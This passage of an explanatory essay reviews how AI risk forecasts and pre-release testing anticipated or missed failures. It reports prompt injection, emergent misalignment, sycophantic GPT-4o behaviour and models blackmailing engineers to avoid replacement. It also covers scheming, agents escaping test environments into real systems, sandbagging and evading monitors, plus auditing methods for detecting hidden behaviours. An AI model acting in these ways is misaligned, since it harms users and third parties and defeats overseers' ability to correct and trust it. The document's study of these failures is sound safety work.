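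Prompt injection is harder to mark. A language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, so it may treat a sentence on a web page as an instruction. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues warned of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system misclassify them, such as a stop sign with a few altered pixels. Both attacks tamper with a system's input, but a driverless car misreads the altered sign, whereas an email assistant reads a hidden instruction correctly and then follows it. Improving the model's accuracy in reading text would not solve this problem, so "absent" would also be a defensible mark.

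Weidinger and colleagues came close to anticipating prompt injection in 2021 but missed it. They described four kinds of malicious use and wrote a fictional exchange for each. In all four, the person typing the request is the one who intends harm. In one, this person gives the model other people's writing and asks it to flag criticism of the government, but nobody has hidden instructions in the writing. With prompt injection, the user is usually the victim, and the attacker may never use the model. The programmer Simon Willison named the attack in September 2022, about a year after Weidinger and colleagues had finished their list.

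The 2018 entry for fake intimate images refers to a warning written after such images had appeared. Brundage and colleagues had predicted the technique, but they expected it to produce convincing fake videos of politicians making inflammatory remarks. They added a paragraph about pornographic videos after people on Reddit began putting other people's faces into them in late 2017, while the paper was still being written. The conservation panel of 2016 similarly foresaw AI but not its demand for energy and water.

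The mark for different behaviour under test is based on a single remark by Amodei and colleagues. They suggested setting "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that a well-behaved system would leave alone, but added that a sufficiently capable system might "see through" the trip wire and avoid it while still doing harm in less obvious ways. They therefore anticipated a model that behaves well because it has recognised a test, but only as a caution about one proposed defence, not as one of their five problems.

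Hallucinations were already happening when Weidinger and colleagues described them, and their paper marked them as observed. It explained the cause well. A model learns which sentences are likely, so one trained on "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may also assign a high probability to "Leila owns a cat", whether or not it is true. The paper argued that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people will rely on it. Hallucinations had become less common by 2026, according to AAP, which makes this argument more relevant. The 2016 mark is for a related warning, that systems can be confidently wrong when they are given unfamiliar data.

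The warnings about scams and hacking are the best examples of foresight in the grid. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues wrote that they knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, but they expected it to change spear phishing, in which a criminal writes a personal message to trick one victim. Good messages took skilled labour, so criminals could send only a few, and AI would ease that trade-off between quantity and quality. In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues still classed fraud and malicious code as anticipated risks. By 2026, underground markets were selling ready-made AI tools for attacks, and AAP reports that an AI agent had placed in the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition.

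Specialists had recognised even these risks before the lists came out. Researchers had shown that a program could write tailored messages on Twitter and get many people to click on a link. In a survey of people attending Black Hat, a security conference, 62% expected attackers to use AI within a year. Brundage and colleagues collected what specialists already suspected and presented it to policymakers, much as the conservation scans did with microplastics.

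The lists are also less independent of one another, and of later research, than they look. Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt helped write both of the first two. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a large database, took a later version of the categories in the third list, from 2021, as a starting framework, partly because that work was so widely cited. An evaluator who tested the 2021 list against failures drawn from the database would partly be testing it against its own categories.

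### Emergent misalignment

None of the three lists contains anything close to a result that Betley and colleagues published in early 2025, and later in *Nature*. They fine-tuned, or further trained, finished AI models that normally gave safe answers. The training examples all came from one narrow task, in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant replied with code that contained a security hole, without mentioning it.

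The models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but they also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up paper. On a selected set of open-ended questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, while the original model almost never did. That rate does not show how often the fine-tuned model would misbehave in ordinary use.

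Two controls help to explain the result. When Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code, the effect did not appear, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. The effect also disappeared when they kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for an educational purpose. The insecure code cannot be the whole explanation. It seems to matter that the assistant in the original examples gave users insecure code they had not asked for, without telling them. A model might learn from this to act like an assistant that harms its users, and then do so on other subjects too. This explanation is plausible, but the controls do not prove it.

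Betley and colleagues found the effect by accident while studying whether fine-tuned models could describe their own behaviour. They had trained a model to write insecure code, and its answers to more general questions were unexpectedly hostile. The experiment was simple enough that other people could probably have done it earlier, but they had no obvious reason to ask a model trained on code about anything other than code.

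They then tried to measure how unexpected their result was, which few discoverers do. Before publishing, they showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents found the real results highly surprising. This is much better evidence than asking people afterwards whether they had expected the results, because the respondents did not know which results were real and so could not adjust their memories to fit.

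A survey like this measures only how surprising a result seems once somebody has described it. A respondent who rates the result as unsurprising might never have thought of it unprompted, or thought to run the experiment. The survey also can't rule out that someone who didn't answer it had predicted the effect.

Specialists knew about part of the danger. Earlier research had shown that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safety training, even when the person doing it meant no harm. Brundage and colleagues had warned in 2018 about data poisoning, in which an attacker adds training examples that cause a system to make mistakes, and Amodei and colleagues had warned about systems failing on unfamiliar inputs. But a model with weakened safety training would be expected to comply more readily with harmful requests, whereas these models gave harmful answers to innocent ones. There is a good case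 that the spread of harmful behaviour from insecure code to unrelated subjects was an unrecognised risk.

### How fast forecasters thought AI would improve

In the second half of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament on threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part. Some were experts in relevant fields and others were superforecasters, who have a strong record on earlier questions. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

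Most of the questions about catastrophe will take decades to settle, but the institute could score 38 nearer-term questions by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well on these overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table uses figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* to show the probabilities they had assigned to the results that language models achieved on three standard tests.

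| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

On MMLU, treating the result as a yes-or-no event, the experts' Brier score would be 0.56 (0.75²) and the superforecasters' 0.86 (0.928²), where lower is better. If the three results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply odds of about one in 740 against all three happening:

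0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 ≈ 0.0013

But the same advances in language models raised all three scores, so it is better to count the results as one large surprise than as three. The superforecasters underestimated AI progress in these years, but that is weak evidence about their judgement on AI in general.

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI on several measures. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would reliably complete tasks that take a person about three hours, but it reached that level in April.

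Todd's forecasts were bolder than most, but several were still too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Predictions about original mathematics were off by much more. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium problems in September 2026.

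Todd blames part of his error on assuming that percentage scores rise in a straight line. A model that goes from 2% to 4% on a hard test has doubled its score. A similar improvement from 10% would take it to 20%, but a straight-line forecast would add two points and predict 12%. He also says he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he set his forecasts roughly halfway between the old trend and the new one.

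Todd's review is not a neutral sample, because he chose which forecasts to discuss and had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows forecasters doing better. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts for tests of software engineering and AI research were also fairly close. One group of forecasters can therefore be accurate about a test that another group gets badly wrong. By Todd's account, forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP and employment.

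The main exception in Epoch AI's comparison was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. A single test doesn't prove that people are worse at forecasting dangerous abilities, but underestimating hacking skill matters more than a similar error in mathematics, because companies and governments need to prepare their defences before AI systems gain such skills.

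### When an error about speed hides a danger

Nearly all these errors concern speed. The forecasters knew that AI might get better at hacking or mathematics, but they got the date or the score wrong. Weidinger and colleagues made a different kind of error by not naming prompt injection at all. Better forecasts of test scores would not have helped them. Someone who predicted the MMLU result exactly in 2022 would have known how well models would do in exams by 2025, but not that a hidden sentence in an email could take control of a model, or that training on insecure code could make one hostile. Forecasting tournaments, like Delphi studies with prepared questions, cover only the dangers that somebody has thought to ask about.

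The two kinds of error can still be connected, because people often use a date to decide what to leave off a list. Weidinger and colleagues excluded risks that depended on abilities several years away, which was a sensible way to keep a long document manageable. But if progress is faster than expected, a danger missing from the list can arrive while the list is still in use. In 2021, a model that can recognise a test and change its behaviour would have seemed a distant prospect. Less than five years later, such behaviour was among the main findings in the press release for the international safety report.

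A similar rule probably kept mirror life out of the 2017 bioengineering scan. That may have done little harm, since mirror bacteria are still at least a decade away. The same rule is riskier in AI. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median estimate of about thirty years for AI to solve a famous mathematical problem, but OpenAI published an AI solution less than two years later. Anyone using that estimate to decide which dangers could wait would have left out those that depended on this ability.

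Amodei and colleagues set no date limit in 2016. They wanted problems that researchers could work on straight away, but they also considered how each might change as systems became more capable. This led to their one-sentence remark that a system might see through trip wires, although the systems they had in mind at the time mostly played video games. They did not have to predict when a system would be able to do this.

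## What testing before release found and missed in AI models

The three lists described how AI systems might fail. Once a company has built a model, it can test it for failures directly. Companies publish some of what they find, and users, doctors and journalists have reported failures that the tests missed.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tests a model before release. Staff first run the model on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Safety evaluations can block a release. In early 2025 these mostly checked whether a malicious user could get the model to do harm, though they also covered its answers about suicide and health. Experienced staff also talk to each model at length, in what they call "vibe checks". Red teams from inside and outside the company test its most capable models and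 risky new products. The last step is an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of users on the old one.

A fixed evaluation can only find failures that somebody has written questions for, just as the software that searches for plant pests can only find those on its list. Hand testers and red teams can find failures that nobody has listed. In an A/B test, real users try the model for their own purposes, but the company mostly sees totals, such as how many people clicked "thumbs up".

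### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when it tested them separately. One was an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company thinks that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its second, on 2 May, it explained why the tests had not stopped the release.

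The fixed evaluations generally looked good, and the A/B test suggested that users liked the new version. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some of the hand testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody named sycophancy as the problem. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI had told the testers to focus on tone and style. OpenAI says only that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. If the article is right, the testers assessed what they were asked to assess, as did the committees that reviewed the mousepox experiment.

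OpenAI had good numbers but also a vague unease. It went ahead because of the positive signals from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor way to settle the matter, because people often like flattery. About 18 months earlier, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one, so a sycophantic model can do better in a test of what users like. OpenAI had also just used similar clicks to train the model, so the test probably had the same bias as the training.

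Hand testers had picked up a weak signal before the update's release, but users were the first to see the failure clearly. By Sunday 27 April, two days after the update had reached everyone, OpenAI could see from users' feedback and its own data that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

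OpenAI had recognised sycophancy as a risk but underrated it. Its staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work had not become part of the release process. A specific test for sycophancy would probably have helped. Anthropic, a rival company, ran several such assessments on a model it released the following month.

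OpenAI promised to add such tests and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even if the numbers looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early and to announce small updates as well as large ones.

OpenAI also decided to give more weight to people who test its models by hand, but it is hard to know how much weight they deserve. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year, and it gave no figure for how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine. Their unease about this update was a strong warning if they had felt it only this once, but meant little if they had felt it about all five. A company could find out how reliable its testers are by having them write down their doubts before every release and checking those doubts afterwards.

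### Blackmail in a fictional company

In May 2025 Anthropic reported a failure that its own staff had found before releasing Claude Opus 4. The report appeared in the model's system card, a public document about its abilities, risks and test results. Anthropic had asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model could read emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair.

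Testers designed a scenario in which Claude Opus 4 could only blackmail an engineer over an affair or accept being replaced by a new system. The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs even when emails in the scenario said that the new system shared its values, and more often when they implied that the new system did not. Earlier models also tried blackmail, but less often. When Claude Opus 4 had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge.

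Other companies' models also attempted blackmail. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested 16 models from several companies in a similar scenario. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Telling models not to use personal information to coerce anyone made blackmail less common but did not eliminate it.

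Critics object that such scenarios are artificial. Real assistants seldom find proof of an affair next to news of their own replacement, and they usually have more than two options. Language models are also trained on a great deal of fiction, so the model might have treated the affair as a plot detail it was meant to use. On this view, the model was continuing a story, and the 84% figure shows little about what it would do in a real office.

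Lynch and colleagues tested part of this objection by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the engineer in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 7% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This counts against the idea that it was merely playing along with a test. But a model's written reasoning is imperfect evidence, because it often left out important influences on the model's behaviour, according to Anthropic's system card.

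The better reply is that the scenario was meant to show whether the behaviour was possible, not how common it was. Like a reverse stress test, it started from the failure. Artificial tests can also show changes between models. If an older model and a newer one are given the same contrived emails and the newer one resorts to blackmail more often, the artificial setup alone doesn't explain the difference. The comparison is useful but not decisive, because the newer model might only be better at guessing what the scenario invites.

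Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an outside organisation, to reduce blind spots in its own work. Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against using it, even inside Anthropic. Anthropic pointed out that in most of these tests Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and that made-up names such as "SocialMedia Co." left the absolute risk uncertain. But Anthropic again compared the model with an earlier one, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and found the increase in scheming and deception "highly concerning".

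Anthropic blamed the early version's behaviour largely on the model's readiness to obey harmful instructions, which the company then worked to correct. Apollo's outside check was on an earlier version, and Anthropic released the final model without Apollo's results for it. Anthropic's own tests of similar scenarios suggested that the final model behaved roughly like other released models. That may well be right, but the evidence that the problem had been fixed came from the company that wanted to release the model.

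Testers saw the blackmail before any user or outsider did. Omohundro had already argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off. Anthropic's staff tested this argument experimentally and found a concrete form of the behaviour in a commercial model. In June 2025, Lynch and colleagues said they had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real use, so nobody could yet count the warning as a successful prediction.

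### Delusions in long conversations

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, was the first to warn of a third kind of failure. In August 2023 he published an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* titled *Will Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots Generate Delusions in Individuals Prone to Psychosis?* He noted that talking to a chatbot feels so much like talking to a person that users easily get the impression that they are, while knowing that they are not. He suspected that this conflict could feed delusions in people prone to them, and that uncertainty about how chatbots work left room for paranoid explanations. He had no actual cases and gave imagined examples, including a user who believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying through the chatbot.

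The press reported cases in May and June 2025. In *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling*, Kashmir Hill of The New York Times described an accountant who asked ChatGPT about the idea that reality is a computer simulation. Over the following days, he came to believe he was trapped in a false world. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, which Hill's article prompted, connects such stories with the sycophantic April update.

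That update cannot be the whole explanation, because the accountant's conversations about the simulation took place in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update. Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, also talked to ChatGPT that May, spending about 300 hours in three weeks on a mathematical theory. He became convinced that he had made a world-changing discovery, although he repeatedly asked the chatbot whether this was realistic. He later described the theory to Google's Gemini, whose response put the chance that it was true close to zero.

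Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, later examined part of Brooks's conversation with automatic classifiers that OpenAI and MIT had published in March 2025. The classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages in his sample as showing unwavering agreement. So before these two conversations began, OpenAI already had a tool that could detect at least one worrying feature of such conversations.

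Clinicians also began to publish cases. *"You're Not Crazy"* (2025), by Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot's replies encouraged the belief and included the phrase "You're not crazy". But she had also gone without sleep and was taking prescription stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis.

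It is therefore hard to tell how much the chatbot contributed. It might have started the delusion, strengthened one that was already forming, or only given it a subject. Mania can also lead to heavy chatbot use, because a person who is becoming manic may sleep less and talk to a chatbot all night. The transcripts show chatbots agreeing with delusional ideas, and each agreement plausibly makes the user more confident and the next message more extreme. But we can't tell from the transcripts what would have happened to the same person without a chatbot.

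In October 2025 OpenAI published its own estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. About 0.07% of users in a given week showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so the number affected was roughly:

800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000

This figure does not measure how many people ChatGPT made ill. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly one person in 300. At that rate, about 2.7 million ChatGPT users would have the illness, and many could show signs of it in conversation even if the chatbot had no effect on them. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are difficult to detect and measure because they are so rare. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, researchers would need to compare similar people who used it differently, or follow users over time to see whether long conversations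 came before their symptoms.

The usual tests before release could hardly have caught this. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that the model's safety training could weaken as a conversation grew longer. A test made up of single questions would miss that weakening. After the April episode, the company also said that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus.

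A small user trial has a different weakness, which is that it can miss a change in a rare event. If a new version raised the weekly rate of these signs by half, from 0.07% to 0.105%, the expected number in a trial with 10,000 users would rise from 7 to 10.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among 800 million users, the same change would add 280,000 people a week.

Outsiders saw this failure first. Østergaard's editorial appeared about 21 months before the first widely read press reports, and in between, at most specialists knew of the risk. OpenAI could have tested his hypothesis without accepting it by having staff play a user with a growing delusion over hundreds of messages and checking whether the model began to agree.

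### Failures found in internal use

By 2026 companies were also monitoring how models behaved while their own staff used them. The evidence in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced that year, includes monitoring during training, an automated audit of the model's behaviour, reports from staff who had tried it, and tests by the outside company Andon Labs.

Anthropic also added 24 hours of testing before staff could use the model as an agent that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the system card, reports that a team ran about a dozen kinds of assessment in parallel and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. But the team missed the most concerning behaviours, which appeared only later, as Anthropic monitored the model in internal use.

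This is still a success compared with the GPT-4o update, because the company saw the problems before releasing the model to the public. Internal use lasts longer than a day of tests and gives a model much more varied work. In the system card for a later model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again reported that internal monitoring had caught rare cases of unwanted behaviour. However, a powerful model can do harm while only staff have access to it, so internal use may reveal a failure too late.

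Evaluations meant to measure a danger can themselves cause harm. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments during cybersecurity evaluations and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

OpenAI had early signs but did not act on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The staff on duty decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, peaked between 11 and 13 July.

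Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data were affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. In its announcement the following day, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". That may accurately describe how it traced the agents, but Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and begun to contain it. OpenAI's staff had, however, seen the behaviour that led to the intrusion.

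Nobody noticed Anthropic's incidents at the time. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which a model had gained access to real systems. The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had not detected anything.

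Anthropic began its search on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The evidence had been in its files for up to three months. Anthropic's monitoring failed mainly because nobody had asked whether agents were getting out until a competitor's disclosure prompted them to.

Anthropic says its models mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. This weakens the objection to artificial scenarios, because a model that behaves badly only when it thinks a situation is fictional can still do damage if the situation is real.

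In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the two companies and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents in which models had behaved in ways that evaluators would consider problematic. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The number of incidents is hard to interpret, because it includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and the companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. Most of the incidents had caused no known harm. Anthropic published a rate for one model, Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs of an evaluation whose tasks could not be solved without escaping. Outsiders need rates like this to compare models, because a total alone does not show how many runs it came from.

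Good test results may also be becoming weaker evidence of safety. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor and less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being caught.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that one model in ten has a serious hidden flaw, that every sound model passes the tests, and that a flawed one passes 20% of the time. The chance that a model which passes is flawed is then:

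(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2%

If flawed models learn to hide the problem and pass 80% of the time, the chance that a model that passes is flawed rises to about 8%, close to the 10% chance before testing. OpenAI has responded by monitoring all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use after release, which takes significant computing power. This gives OpenAI another opportunity to catch a failure, but the model can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors too when asked.

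## Methods that might find unforeseen AI failures early

Most tests before release check for failures that somebody has already described, which is how a version of GPT-4o that flattered users could do well on them and reach the public. Other methods rely less on a list of known failures. Testers can explore a model freely, analysts can study the people and software around it, and companies can collect reports of problems in use. None of these methods has a long record with AI, so the evidence comes mostly from small experiments and from other industries.

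### Open-ended red teaming

Companies seldom commit to open-ended red teaming, the search for kinds of failure that nobody has listed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks, which set out how a company will manage catastrophic risks. One of the 65 criteria was a commitment to search for unknown risks before release, using the company's own staff (70% of the score) and outsiders (30%). Amazon scored 10%, G42 and NVIDIA each scored 7%, and the other nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, scored zero.

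Even Amazon's score of 10% means only that it barely mentions the idea. Amazon and G42 say that red teaming may turn up new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks". Companies scored a little higher on watching for new risks after release. Meta scored 63%, G42 and Cohere scored 25%, and no other company scored more than 10%.

These scores measure written promises, and a company may do more than it promises. Anthropic scored zero although it had described open-ended red teaming in 2022 and used an automated form of it on Claude Opus 4. A written promise is still useful because it makes a practice harder to drop quietly when a release is late. OpenAI's first framework included a dedicated effort to identify new categories of risk, but Stelling and colleagues found no such commitment in the later version. The law may even discourage these promises, because California can fine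 a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework.

Anthropic has built an AI agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model at once. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, it found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. It also surfaced behaviours in real models that nobody had planted, such as Claude's tendency to drift into a state of "spiritual bliss". But the agent produces many transcripts that might be concerning, and a person has to read them and decide which matter.

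Some tools that appear open-ended still require the user to know what kind of failure to look for. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes one that finds varied examples of unintended behaviour before release, but the user must first describe the type of failure in words, such as "unwarranted rebuttals". *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reviews a range of detectors for unusual behaviour and concludes that each works only if the behaviour is known in advance.

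Testers need less foresight when they compare a model with its previous version. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a system that gives both versions the same prompts, proposes differences in plain language, and checks them on new prompts. A tester using it on a model trained to write insecure code would not have to suspect in advance that the model had become hostile, but the prompts would have to include questions unrelated to code.

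### Blind audits

Nobody can calculate what share of a model's flaws ordinary red teaming finds, because nobody has a complete list of those flaws. Blind audits avoid this problem by having one team plant a flaw in a model and another team try to find it without knowing what it is. Karger and Schell did much the same when they hid a trap door in Multics and waited to see whether Honeywell would notice.

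In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that objective. Four teams of researchers then investigated the model. The three that could examine its internal workings and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. This is worrying because outside testers often have no more access than the fourth team, although a single failure could have been bad luck.

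Anthropic later gave the same problem to AI agents, which it could run many times. A single agent solved it in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and often became fixed on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Success again depended on tools for examining the model's internals and searching its training data. These rates may be too high, because Anthropic had used the same problem to develop the agents.

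Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or cheating on programming tests, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator that could only chat with a model identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The rate was 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue as ordinary text outside the chat format. On the hardest group of models, the average across all tools was only 22.2%.

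The investigator knew there was something to find and could submit ten guesses per run, with one correct guess counting as success. A company with ten suspicions about a real model would not know whether any was right, and checking them all would take time. The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones because, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out, narrow training of this kind leaves traces that a flaw with more diffuse origins might not.

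In one of the misses, a model had learned to become far more peppy as a conversation went on. Summaries of its conversations described the rising enthusiasm directly, but investigators took it for sycophancy, a familiar problem, and missed the planted behaviour. People could easily make the same mistake with a new kind of failure.

Audits that include models not trained to misbehave also test for false alarms. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave a human auditor five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. An AI agent first produced about 2,100 test transcripts, which the auditor used to classify all five models correctly within two hours. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right about 3% of the time.

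The AI agent's own reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually judged individual transcripts correctly, but averaging the scores over thousands of transcripts hid the clear cases of sabotage. The medians in the conservation scans can similarly hide a minority's concern. The auditor did better by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. This was an easy case because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide, yet a company that relied on the agent's summary would still have missed two of them.

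A blind audit can give stronger evidence that a search method is poor than that it is good, because the people who plant the flaws have to think of them first. A team that finds every planted flaw might still miss one that neither side had imagined.

### Scenarios with a price

Shell's planners refused to give their scenarios probabilities, which made the scenarios hard to score or use in a budget. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that writers produce detailed stories of AI catastrophes and that insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each catastrophe is and what it would cost.

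Their model is an exercise that the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program set for insurers. In the scenario, a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and the wind carries radioactive caesium about 10 kilometres to the north-east. The insurers had to estimate property damage, lost business and medical claims from workers. Nothing like this had ever happened, but the scenario was specific enough for an insurer to look up which of its customers were in the affected area.

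For AI, the procedure would run as follows:

1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit or part of a government, writes a story that leads step by step to a catastrophe.
2. It sends the story to the underwriters, who estimate the probability and the losses.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters follow real events and update their other estimates.
4. The agency combines the results into a revised estimate of the risk.
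5. It publishes the story and the estimate.
6. It writes a new story, and the process starts again.

In one example, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway. If underwriters put the chance of this at 0.2% a year and the losses at $50 billion, the expected loss would be $100 million a year. A government could compare that with the cost of a safeguard.

The evidence so far is a mathematical model, not a trial. Carpenter and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the process gives better estimates than relying on past disasters alone. One assumption is that nobody forgets a scenario once someone has imagined it. The 1992 letter about mirror life is a counterexample, since funders backed mirror cells 27 years later despite its warning.

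The detail that makes a story easy to price also makes it improbable. A bomb at that corner at that hour is almost certain not to happen, so underwriters would have to price the whole class of similar attacks, and they might count overlapping stories twice. They would also have very little data to support a figure like 0.2%. Carpenter and colleagues sensibly want the underwriters to be independent of the writers, who may come to believe their own stories. The method seems most promising for underrated risks, which people know about but have never tried to price. It can find an unrecognised risk only if a writer happens to think of it.

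### Hazard analysis from engineering

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, relies less on inspiration. Like a reverse stress test, it starts from the losses people want to avoid. Analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives instructions to each part of the system and what information comes back. For every instruction, they ask four standard questions about how it could be unsafe. Finally, they look for what might cause each unsafe action.

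The table applies the four questions to a cybersecurity test in which an AI agent is supposed to stay inside a closed environment.

| How an action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | Staff let the test continue after the agent reaches the internet |
| Someone takes it when it does harm | Staff stop the agent halfway through a change to a live system, which then fails |
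| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Staff stop the test after the agent has copied real passwords |
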